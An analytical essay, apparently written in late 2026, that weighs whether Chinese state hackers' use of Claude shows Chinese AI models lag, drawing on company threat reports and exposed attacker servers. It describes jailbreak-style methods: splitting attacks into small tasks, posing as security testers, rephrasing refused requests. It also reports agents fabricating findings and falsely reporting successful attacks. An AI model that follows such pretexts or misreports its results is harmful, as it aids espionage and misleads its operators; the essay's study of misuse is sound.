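# Does State Hackers' Use of US AI Models Show That Chinese Models Are Behind?

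## The claim and the background needed to test it

In November 2025 the US company Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI model Claude for espionage. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company judged "with high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. China rejected the charge, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). The choice of Claude was puzzling, because Chinese companies had by then published capable models that anyone could download and run privately. A popular explanation is that the Chinese models were not good enough, and that China is behind in AI and will remain so.

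### Three steps in one claim

That answer makes three inferences: the hackers used a US model, so they needed it; they needed it, so Chinese models are worse; and Chinese models are worse now, so they will stay worse. Each inference needs its own evidence, because any one of them can fail while the others hold.

A company can tell from its logs that hackers used its model. Reliance is a stronger condition, because the hackers relied on Claude only if they could not have done the work about as well with something else they had. Logs of Claude requests cannot show that. Anthropic notes that it can see only the use of Claude, so it cannot tell whether the same group ran a Chinese model for other parts of the job or could easily have switched to one.

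Penn (2025), in *China's AI Revolution*, ran the popular reasoning backwards. Chinese developers already had some of the best models in the world, Penn argued, so a Chinese state group would not have bothered with an Anthropic product, and Anthropic had offered no evidence that one did. Penn and the people who think China is behind disagree about Chinese models, but they share a premise, which is that hackers pick whichever model is most capable. If hackers also weigh habit, price, convenience or the software that comes with a model, their choice of Claude neither proves that Chinese models are worse nor discredits the report. (Penn's complaint about missing evidence is a separate matter, and has to be judged separately.)

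Even if the hackers did need Claude, they may have needed only one skill, a dependable service, or Anthropic's software more than its model, and they are one group doing one kind of work. The direct way to find out whether Chinese models are worse is to give both countries' models the same tasks and count the successes. Such tests could show that Chinese models are behind even if no hacker had ever needed Claude, so refuting the inference from the hackers' use of Claude would not show that the two countries are level.

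The forecast in the last step needs another kind of evidence, because a comparison made on a single date cannot show a trend. It requires a series of comparisons over time and some account of what drives progress on each side, such as the supply of chips and how much Chinese developers learn from US models.

### The developers and their models in December 2026

All the companies in question make large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then write prose and computer code, answer questions and plan tasks. Three US developers lead the field:

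- Anthropic makes Claude. Its most capable generally available model is Claude Fable 5.2, which it launched on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Its leading public model is GPT-6.2 Astra.
- Google makes Gemini, now in its fourth generation, with versions such as Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

Four Chinese developers matter most for the comparison:

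- DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its cheap R1 model upset stock markets. Its current model is V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) introduced in September as the smallest of a new family, with a larger V4.1-Pro to follow.
- Alibaba makes the Qwen models. It launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.
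- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi. Its leading model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, which the company presents in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* as its most capable open-weight model.
- Z.ai, the international brand of the company Zhipu, makes GLM. The newest version, GLM-5.4, reached subscribers to its coding service on 23 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

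In mid-September 2026, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) listed Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max in its overview of the most important Chinese models. By early December, all four had successors. Only models of the same date can be compared fairly. The hackers whom Anthropic caught in September 2025 were choosing among models much older than any of these, so the quality of Kimi K3.1 Pro is irrelevant to what they could have used instead of Claude.

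### Open-weight and closed models

A trained model consists of its parameters, or weights, which are billions or even trillions of numbers adjusted during training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them. DeepSeek, for instance, posts the files of V4.1-Flash on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The same page gives the few lines of commands needed to start the model on one's own server. The main obstacle is hardware. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, and at one byte each they take up roughly 550 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary desktop computer has, though a large company or a government agency can easily afford it. DeepSeek cannot see the questions users ask a model run this way, or stop it from answering. As DW notes in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), users can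 also fine-tune such a model, which means training it further for their own purposes.

With a closed model, only the developer and a few partners have the weights. The user sends a request over the internet, and the developer's or partner's computers run the model and return the answer. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 all work this way. This lets the developer keep records, refuse requests and close accounts.

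A model's safeguards are its refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes several. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, and automatic filters send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. Security teams and life scientists whose legitimate work suffers can apply for looser restrictions, and may then get Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model as Fable with different safeguards. The same model will therefore do more for some customers than for others, and a hacker who has to work through the safeguards may get much less out of Claude than a test of the model without them would suggest.

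The developer of an open-weight model has to build its safeguards into the weights before release, because it can't control the model afterwards. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. This kind of safeguard complicates the comparison between countries. A filter in front of a model leaves its abilities intact, whereas a model that never saw the relevant training data may be worse at hacking. A low score on a hacking test could then reflect the developer's choice rather than the limit of what it could build.

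Chinese models are no longer all open-weight. Alibaba keeps the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships, and Stan reports that Alibaba too removed training data meant to improve attack skills while keeping data for defensive work. Developers may also release a model's weights some time after they start selling access to it. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

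Many users of open-weight models rent access from the developer instead of downloading the model. Those who rent from DeepSeek or Moonshot are about as exposed to the developer, and as dependent on it, as Claude's users are with Anthropic. From 14 September 2026, DeepSeek used V4.1-Flash to answer all requests for its older V4-Pro model. Customers of the service had to accept the change, but anyone who had downloaded V4-Pro could keep running it.

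Companies that serve closed models can find misuse in their logs and publish it. If a hacking group runs a downloaded open model on its own hardware, no AI company has logs of that use. Public reports would therefore feature US models heavily even if Chinese hackers did most of their work on Chinese ones.

### The model and the software that runs it

A language model on its own produces only text, so it cannot open a file or scan a network. To do work on a computer, it needs an agent framework, which is software that turns the model's text into actions. Anthropic's framework is Claude Code, DeepSeek has one called DeepSeek Harness, and outside projects such as OpenCode work with models from several developers.

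The framework first sends the model a goal and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with a command, such as one to list the files in a folder. The framework runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back, and the model replies with its next command. This loop can repeat hundreds of times with little human input, which is what people mean when they say a model acts as an agent.

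The two parts are often interchangeable. Many developers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a program written for one model can usually run another once the web address and model name are changed. Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, using a general command-line tool with no special link to Moonshot. DeepSeek's instructions for V4.1-Flash use the same format for a copy running on the user's own machine.

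"The hackers used Claude Code" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that Anthropic's software was running Anthropic's model, or that it was running another company's. It may also mean that the attackers used Anthropic's and another company's products side by side, as in the operation described in Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*. There is less doubt about the case Anthropic reported in November 2025, because the company itself saw the requests to Claude. But if a group picked Claude Code because it was the most convenient framework, that choice doesn't show what the group thought of Chinese models. Test scores call for the same caution. When a test has a model carry out long tasks, the score depends on both the model and its framework, and a better framework can raise a weaker model's score.

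### Gap and lag

People who say that China is behind may be referring to either the capability gap or the lag. The capability gap is the difference in what two models can do on the same date. The lag expresses that difference in time, as the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level.

Suppose that on a test of 100 tasks, the leading model solves 70 in December and its rival solves 58. The gap is 12 tasks. If the leader's developer had a model in June that solved 58, the lag is six months. If *L*(*t*) is the leader's score at date *t* and *F*(*t*) is the follower's, the gap is *L*(*t*) − *F*(*t*), and the lag is the time *d* for which *L*(*t* − *d*) = *F*(*t*). When the leader improves at a steady rate, the gap equals that rate multiplied by the lag. In the example, two tasks a month times six months gives the gap of 12 tasks.

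The gap in scores can therefore change even if the lag in time does not. If the leader had been gaining four tasks a month, the same six-month lag would have produced a gap of 24 tasks. Near the top of a test, the gap shrinks. When the leader solves 99 tasks and the follower 97, the gap is only two tasks, although the leader may have passed 97 six months earlier. A narrowing gap can mean that the follower is catching up or that the test has become too easy, and only a harder test can show which.

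Ordinary reporting uses both measures, sometimes in the same article. In July 2026, DW wrote that China had gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind, which describes the lag, though DW does not explain where the five-year figure came from. Later in the article, the technology specialist Alvin Graylin describes the gap as a difference of 1 to 2% that most customers would not pay for. Both statements could be true. A few months' delay may hardly matter to most customers, but an intelligence service trying to break into a well-defended network may care about the few tasks that only the newest model can do.

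### Access from China

Chinese users cannot simply sign up for the leading US services. Anthropic's terms exclude China and OpenAI's products are unavailable there, which has encouraged the growth of domestic models, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in excluded regions, wherever those companies operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). It said that Chinese companies had kept using its services through subsidiaries in other countries, and that Chinese law could compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore.

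People in China therefore tend to use US models through an intermediary. A private user who takes that trouble presumably sees some advantage in the US product. The inference is weaker for state hackers, who routinely disguise their location and for whom another false identity takes little extra effort. Indirect access also makes it harder for the US company to identify its users. Its records may show a customer in Singapore or an account under an invented name, and it has to work out from other clues who the user really is.

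## What US AI companies report about state misuse of their models

### The campaign of September 2025

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them. It called the group behind the activity GTG-1002. GTG stands for "generative threat group", the company's label for people it catches abusing AI. Anthropic's full report describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into "a handful" of them. Anthropic does not name any of the victims.

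The group had written software around Claude Code that split each operation into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, each of which saw only its own job. The operators also told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. People chose the targets, approved the step from scouting to attacking, and made the final decision on which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

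The estimate describes how the work was divided between people and Claude, but gives little indication of how useful Claude's work was. Anthropic writes that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything it told them. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

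Anthropic's main evidence that Claude worked largely alone is the pace. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for people typing instructions. Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the error the next day. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, published the following week, still repeated the error, describing the hackers' agents as executing thousands of actions per second.

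Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model the hackers used, compare it with other developers' models, or claim that only Claude would have worked. The hackers' other tools were mostly freely available security-testing programs, which they connected to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools. Another model could in principle have replaced Claude, though it might have performed less well. Anthropic thinks the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models", but doesn't say whether that includes Chinese models.

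### Doubts about the report

Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's announcement. Murray (2025) set out their complaints a few days later in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. The most concrete is that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. Investigators usually publish these so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Murray, of the University of Melbourne, pointed out that the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners had recently done so for other Chinese state hacking. Without these traces, possible victims could not tell whether the same group had attacked them, and outside experts had little evidence to check Anthropic's conclusions against.

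Murray also doubted that Claude had worked as reliably as the report implied, because programming agents often refuse requests, flatter the user or make things up. Murray was not surprised that such an agent could carry out many steps in a break-in, since they resemble ordinary programming. Murray suggested that Claude's false reports of success might explain why the hackers succeeded against so few of their targets.

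Penn, unlike Murray, disputed that the hackers worked for China. Anthropic says it has high confidence that they did, but it doesn't publish its evidence, so outsiders can't check the claim. In September 2026 it called the same operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", a weaker phrase, without explaining the change. The change may just be loose wording. Anthropic's judgement still deserves some weight because it can see account details and conversations that nobody else can.

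Anthropic has partly met the complaint about technical traces. It said in 2025 that it had shared information with the authorities and the affected organisations, and its 2026 report lists indicators for several newer operations. The doubts about Claude's autonomy all weaken the case that the hackers relied on it, because if Claude did less of the useful work than Anthropic thought, they had less reason to need it.

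### The Chinese cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Eight of the hacking, surveillance and weapons cases are linked to China, though some of the links are loose.

| Purpose | Case | Who was behind it, in Anthropic's judgement | What they used Claude for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha; no named state sponsor | Targeting about 50 organisations, looking for unknown software flaws, collecting foreign military documents |
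| Surveillance | GTG-14010 | Probably a contractor for state security (low confidence) | Profiling people in Syria and trying to recruit them to inform on Uyghur army units |
| Surveillance | GTG-14020 | A government-aligned intelligence operation | Files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures |
| Surveillance | GTG-14021 | People linked to municipal police and state security bodies | Tracking petitioners, dissidents and protests in China and abroad |
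| Surveillance | GTG-14022 | A contractor for government clients (medium confidence) | Daily briefings that scored news and posts by political sensitivity |
| Weapons | GTG-17001 | Someone associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer | A specification and a proposal of over 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system |
| Weapons | GTG-17002 | A defence researcher linked to institutes including the military's Academy of Military Sciences | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences |
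| Weapons | GTG-17003 | A defence intelligence writer leading a team of three | Reports on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers |

None of the nine influence operations in the report came from China. Anthropic traced them to Russia, Iran, Turkey and countries in the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. The categories overlap, though, because the group behind the Syrian operation also planned mass complaints and bot posts against Uyghur journalists. A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 20 fake dating apps, but this was commercial fraud, and Anthropic does not connect it to the state.

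The 2026 report contains no Chinese hacking operation with a firm link to the government, so its hacking case is weak evidence about state hackers. Two of the operators were undergraduates in Hunan province. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an attack-focused job at QiAnXin, another security company. Anthropic calls their work espionage, and the thirteen AI agents they kept running did collect material that a state would want, including US military and government web pages. But when the operators broke into networks by hand, they concentrated on victims inside China. They may have been working for a contractor or building a portfolio. The case does show how useful Claude could be to skilled hackers. In a single month, one of the group's automated searches found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment.

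The link to the state is much stronger in the surveillance cases. One user in the religious affairs operation said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors, and a local state security bureau wrote a manual for colleagues based on its use of Claude. Claude mostly did office work, such as translating and summarising foreign sources and filling in official templates. According to Anthropic, a religious affairs unit that once needed many teams of analysts was now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. In the Syrian operation, Claude let someone who knew no Arabic hold conversations in the local dialect for days.

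All this was plainly useful to the security services, but it is unclear whether they needed Claude for it, because translating articles and filling in templates are among the most common uses of language models of every origin. Claude also declined some requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of false identities. It refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but when the user rephrased the request, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens for police "control".

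The weapons cases included harder technical work. The researcher behind the radar-jamming software had Claude build about 16 modules and took them through 12 versions. Midway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and missile batteries. The same person ran another model, which Anthropic does not name, on an internal network and connected the finished software to it. Anthropic could not monitor or switch off that model.

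A consultant for Mali's intelligence service divided the work in the same way. The consultant used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, but the system runs on local models. It stayed in place after Anthropic closed the account, so a state can depend on a US model to build a system without needing that model afterwards.

### Which Claude models they used

Anthropic says that the misuse involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines of Claude, which are less capable than Fable and Mythos. The one exception was a case of distillation, in which another developer collects a model's answers to train its own. Anthropic does not say which of the three lines were used in the Chinese cases in the table, so readers cannot tell whether the police used the cheap Haiku or the much stronger Opus.

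Anthropic says that safeguards kept Fable and Mythos out of the other cases. It can only report the misuse it found, and a careful user might have escaped notice. But if this is right, these users did not have the best US model. To show that they were better off with Claude than with a Chinese alternative, as the popular argument requires, one would have to compare the Chinese models of the time with Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. A Chinese model could have been much worse than Fable and still good enough to replace what the police were using.

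One of the five biological cases in the report suggests that people evade regional bans even to use a weak Claude model, not only to get the most capable model in the world. A researcher studying bird flu in a region that Anthropic does not serve reached Claude through rented US servers and an anonymous email account. Anthropic's filters blocked the sensitive work on its stronger models, but the researcher continued for weeks with the older Sonnet 4, then moved to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic phased out Sonnet 4. Anthropic judged that these two models mostly provided clerical help. It withholds the country in all five biological cases, so none of them is evidence about China.

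### Russian spies on the same service

The most elaborate state hacking operation in the 2026 report is Russian. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency. It used Claude at every stage and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it.

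In this case, there is evidence besides Anthropic's logs. Anthropic notes that Microsoft's threat intelligence team had described one part of the operation, an attack on hotel guests' internet connections, in July 2026.

Russian spies' use of Claude is a useful comparison with Chinese hackers' use of it. Both groups could freely download DeepSeek or Qwen, and both had to disguise their location to use Claude. Faced with much the same choice, both used Claude, as did the Iranian security units, criminal gangs and lone French-speaking activist in the same report. Russia has no AI developer to rival the leading US and Chinese ones, so its spies' use of Claude is not evidence about the quality of a Russian competitor.

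The fact that some of these users were Chinese adds little evidence that Chinese models are behind, whether the users chose Claude for its quality or its convenience. The Chinese models in question were open to everyone, so Chinese hackers did not have a good domestic option that others lacked.

OpenAI's reports also cover many countries. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, June 2025) describes fraudulent job applicants whose behaviour matched North Korean schemes. Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) describes Russians who promoted their government's views with AI-written posts and an invented index of national "sovereignty". In October 2026 OpenAI banned another Russian group, which ran a sham research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence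 Operations* (2026), the group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see the group use its models to produce campaign material.

### Signs of Chinese models in the same operations

OpenAI found a similar report-writer in China, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement. This case is the best evidence in any of the company reports on whether a state operation depended on a US model. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. The plan included fake complaints from foreign residents and posts accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious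 uses of our models* (2026), the operation appeared to have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

OpenAI checked the user's claims by searching for an unusual hashtag from the progress report. It found the hashtag on several platforms from late October, next to cartoons attacking Takaichi. One account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI believes that they did not come from its models. Few people saw the material. Videos on one channel had no more than four views each, and the most-viewed cartoon OpenAI found on one art site had 108. The refusal did not stop the campaign, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT's help would have made it more effective.

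The user's other reports described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province alone and thousands of fake accounts. They also mentioned AI models, most of them Chinese, running on the operators' own computers. One monthly report listed DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and the image-recognition program YOLOv8 among the systems that teams in the province had tried. OpenAI could not confirm this. An official reporting to superiors may well exaggerate how modern the unit is, but has little obvious reason to invent model names.

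The October 2025 issue of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* also describes Chinese-language accounts that sought help with deceptive emails and malicious software, and asked how DeepSeek could automate more of the work. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and US universities, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). IT Brew (2025) reported that other users, linked to Chinese government bodies, asked for help with profiling and large-scale social media monitoring. In February 2026, OpenAI described another group, which it thought was likely Chinese, that wrote to US state officials and policy analysts in the name of an invented consulting firm and offered them paid work, in what resembled an attempt to recruit informants.

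In June 2026 OpenAI banned two more networks of accounts that probably originated in China. One posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity bills. OpenAI thinks a private Chinese company ran it for provincial governments. The other attacked US tariffs and technology policy, and its operators used the vocabulary of China's public security system. Both networks used US technology to try to turn Americans against US technology. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls this ironic, but adds that the company is "not in a position to determine what drove this choice". It also refers back to the Chinese models in OpenAI's February report. OpenAI did not conclude from the case that its product is superior, although it had a commercial interest in saying so.

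In its 2026 report, Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude, as part of their distillation effort, and returning Claude's answers as their own. Anthropic could therefore read requests from people who had never chosen Claude. A user probably affiliated with the Chinese military thought they were asking Moonshot's Kimi to analyse camera footage of one person's movements around Chengdu. Engineers building a case management system for a city police force thought they were using DeepSeek, as did an IT operator working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry.

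These users had picked Chinese models for sensitive state work, which contradicts the idea that security services will always choose a US model if they can get one. But the answers they received came from Claude, so their satisfaction with "Kimi" or "DeepSeek" is not evidence of those models' quality. An analyst who looked only at the traffic reaching Anthropic would have wrongly concluded that these Chinese and Russian state users had chosen Claude.

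### Counting from one company's logs

The reports contain many more Chinese state users of US models than of Chinese ones, as one would expect from companies that see only their own services. A simple formula makes clear how little this reveals about the true proportions. Suppose that *N* is the number of Chinese state operations that use AI, *u* the share of them that use a US model, *d* the share of those that the US companies detect, and *p* the share of detected cases that they publish. The number of published cases is then

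*N* × *u* × *d* × *p*.

If there are 100 operations and all of them use US models, and the companies detect 20% and publish half of what they detect, the public will read about ten cases. If there are 1,000 operations and only 10% use US models, the public will again read about ten. In the first world Chinese agencies use US models for everything, and in the second they use them for a tenth of their AI operations, yet the published record looks the same. (The numbers are invented. The companies publish none of the four quantities.)

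The available totals don't count Chinese state misuse separately. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, but this figure covers cases worldwide and includes ordinary criminals. Anthropic says that it selects its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical. Its closest equivalent to a systematic count is a sweep of 30 days of activity connected to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", which found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and Anthropic doesn't say how many were Chinese.

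The picture of influence operations depends on which company is reporting. Anthropic's 2026 report describes nine, none of them Chinese, while OpenAI published three Chinese ones in the first half of the same year. Someone who read only Anthropic's report might wrongly conclude that China had lost interest in AI propaganda. The difference may reflect whose models Chinese propagandists prefer, what each company looks for, or what each decides to publish. Google and Microsoft also publish threat reports, which have the same limitation when their investigators work from their own customers' activity.

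Some operators also move between services. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation, which OpenAI recognised as the work of people it had banned the year before. OpenAI also told Anthropic about someone who kept returning to ChatGPT after being banned, and Anthropic used the tip to find a Kenyan propagandist. Sharing information this way lets US companies follow a user from one company's service to another's, but not to a downloaded model.

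Companies are also more likely to catch careless users. Those whom Anthropic and OpenAI could tie most firmly to the Chinese state had often revealed themselves by stating their job, pasting in official templates or asking for help with reports to their superiors. A disciplined intelligence service would avoid such mistakes, and if it worried about secrecy, it would have good reason to keep its most sensitive work off foreign servers. The published cases may therefore overrepresent police offices and contractors doing paperwork, relative to the hackers whose choice of model started the argument.

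## What exposed attack servers and outside investigators show

Hackers sometimes leave their servers open to the internet, where anyone who finds them can read the files. Security companies search for such servers, and in 2026 they found several that held records of AI use, including settings, instructions to models and logs of the models' work. Unlike Anthropic's logs, an attacker's files may show Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen in use together, and which model did which job. Unit 42, a team at the US security company Palo Alto Networks, found one of these servers. Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, told IT Brew that the team had read the hacker's configuration files and instructions to the models, and "could see them testing and trying various attacks".

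Such files also help show how much the hackers relied on a particular model. A server with several models set up on it shows what alternatives the hackers had and which model they used. Investigators who start from the victim's side, by cleaning up after a break-in or analyzing malware, usually see less. They can often tell that the attackers used AI, but not who made it.

### DeepSeek inside Claude Code

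In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found an open folder with 2,431 files on a server in Hong Kong. Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the folder held source code stolen from victims, copies of login pages for stealing passwords, notes in Simplified Chinese and hundreds of files of AI output. Security Affairs attributed this operation to "Claude Code and DeepSeek" in its headline. The files show that Claude Code ran the commands, kept the sessions going and handled several tasks in parallel, while DeepSeek V4 Pro planned the attacks, wrote the scripts and made the decisions.

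Hunt.io calls this a "two-model split", which is confusing because Claude Code is an agent framework, not a model. Hunt.io names no Claude model in the files and does not say whether any request reached Anthropic. If DeepSeek answered every request, the operation could not have appeared in Anthropic's logs of Claude requests, and Anthropic could not have stopped it by cutting off access to Claude. Hunt.io also likens the case to the campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. Both used Claude Code, but GTG-1002, the group in that campaign, ran it with Claude as the model.

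The AI logs cover five days, from 8 to 12 June. The hackers took employees' names and national ID numbers from a Thai government system and broke into an Afghan government application that held citizens' complaints. They also broke into two Taiwanese companies, one in chemicals and one in telecoms equipment. They scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries and began building fake pages for the council of Washington, D.C. and a county in Pennsylvania, but Hunt.io found no break-in at a US government body. Hunt.io does not say how much the AI contributed to each successful break-in. Even so, the hackers put a Chinese model at the centre of an operation against foreign governments and companies, and the popular argument depends on the assumption that Chinese hackers would avoid doing so.

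It is less certain that they worked for the Chinese state. Hunt.io calls the link "suspected" and names no group. It cites the language of the notes, the Hong Kong servers, a connection to malware that another security company had tentatively linked to China, and the choice of targets. The targets are the strongest evidence, because Afghan citizens' complaints are more useful to an intelligence service than to a thief. But anyone can rent a server in Hong Kong, and the same servers also supported attacks on payment and billing companies in Europe, Australia and Asia, which would suit ordinary criminals.

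Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (3 September 2026) describes a second case, with different servers, tools and targets. Hunt.io traced five open folders to an operator using the name "Nie". The operator's framework, SecFlow, divided an attack among several AI workers. Each worker could run on Claude, Qwen or DeepSeek, and the operator could change the model without changing how SecFlow assigned tasks.

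SecFlow had five ready-made combinations of agent software and model. Two used Anthropic's software, one with Claude and the other with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three used Qwen Code, Alibaba's equivalent, one with Qwen and two with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek was therefore the most common model, used in three of the five combinations, but it would not appear in a count based only on the software.

The operator could choose among the three models, and Hunt.io does not say how often each was used. Still, the operator took care not to depend on one model, building the system so that any of the three could do the work. That does not show that they did it equally well. The operator evidently wanted Claude as well, and ran a private relay to reach it. Another of the operator's addresses hosted a program that pools subscriptions to services such as OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's. The operator seems to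 have found US models worth some trouble but could carry on without them.

The victims make it hard to see this operator as a Chinese state hacker. The deepest break-in was at the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. The operator took 822 staff account records, passwords and health documents that included patient information, and created an extra account with high privileges. The other confirmed break-ins were at a Chinese education company's AI platform and a university's campus card system. The operator also targeted Indonesia's foreign ministry, businesses in Vietnam and the archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party. All of these could interest a Chinese intelligence service, but none is on Hunt.io's list of confirmed compromises. Hunt.io does not attribute the campaign to any state. The operator may have been a contractor with mixed clients, a data thief or someone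 building skills. The two students in Hunan whom Anthropic caught had a similarly mixed record.

Errors also spread from one AI worker to another. One worker reported a successful attack without evidence, and SecFlow passed the claim on to later tasks. More than 27 further tests failed, yet workers kept getting assignments that assumed the attack had worked. Anthropic had described the same weakness in Claude. Hunt.io doesn't say which model made the false claim, so the episode isn't evidence against either country's models. According to Hunt.io, the confirmed break-ins still relied on exposed services, old software and stolen passwords.

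### One hacker and several models

The server that Unit 42 found belonged to one person in Zhuhai, a city in southern China. Unit 42, which published the case on 30 July 2026, describes the person as an opportunist who claims to be a security researcher, and does not connect them to any government. The case is still useful because the hacker had set up both US and Chinese models and mostly used one.

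That model was DeepSeek, which the hacker ran in an open-source framework called Hermes Agent and directed through Telegram. The server also held Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Qwen Code with a choice of Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models (MiniMax is another Chinese developer). The ten entries in Claude Code's records, from three sessions, were connection tests, checks of which model was active and a request to install software. Qwen Code had been open for two sessions.

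Codex's role is harder to judge because the hacker had limited its local storage of responses, and Unit 42 recovered none of its conversations. Unit 42 did find a list of folders to which Codex had full access, including those in which the hacker developed attacks. It calls the overlap between these folders and the successful campaigns "notable", but cannot confirm that Codex contributed anything. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Codex may still have answered other requests before the account was disabled. The claim that this hacker barely used US models is therefore well supported for Claude but uncertain for OpenAI's models.

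Unit 42 recovered a long DeepSeek session from 7 May 2026 and found no human instructions in it after the first task. DeepSeek picked a software product with a known flaw, found 84 installations, failed to get in and dropped the product as not worth more effort. It then compared ten product families and chose a more widespread program with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these and found three running vulnerable versions, but could not break into any of them. All the confirmed damage came from separate attacks that the hacker ran by hand. These took data from three organisations and let the hacker run commands on 11 other systems.

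The failed attacks do not prove that DeepSeek is not good enough. Unit 42 blames the targets, which happened to require a login or lacked a setting that the attack needed, and thinks the attack would have worked on less protected ones. These obstacles would have stopped the same attack from any model. The hacker's manual attacks succeeded, but they were aimed at different products, so they can't be used to judge DeepSeek. A stronger model might still have chosen better targets or found another way in. Settling this would require testing a second model on the same targets, and the surviving records don't show that the hacker tried one.

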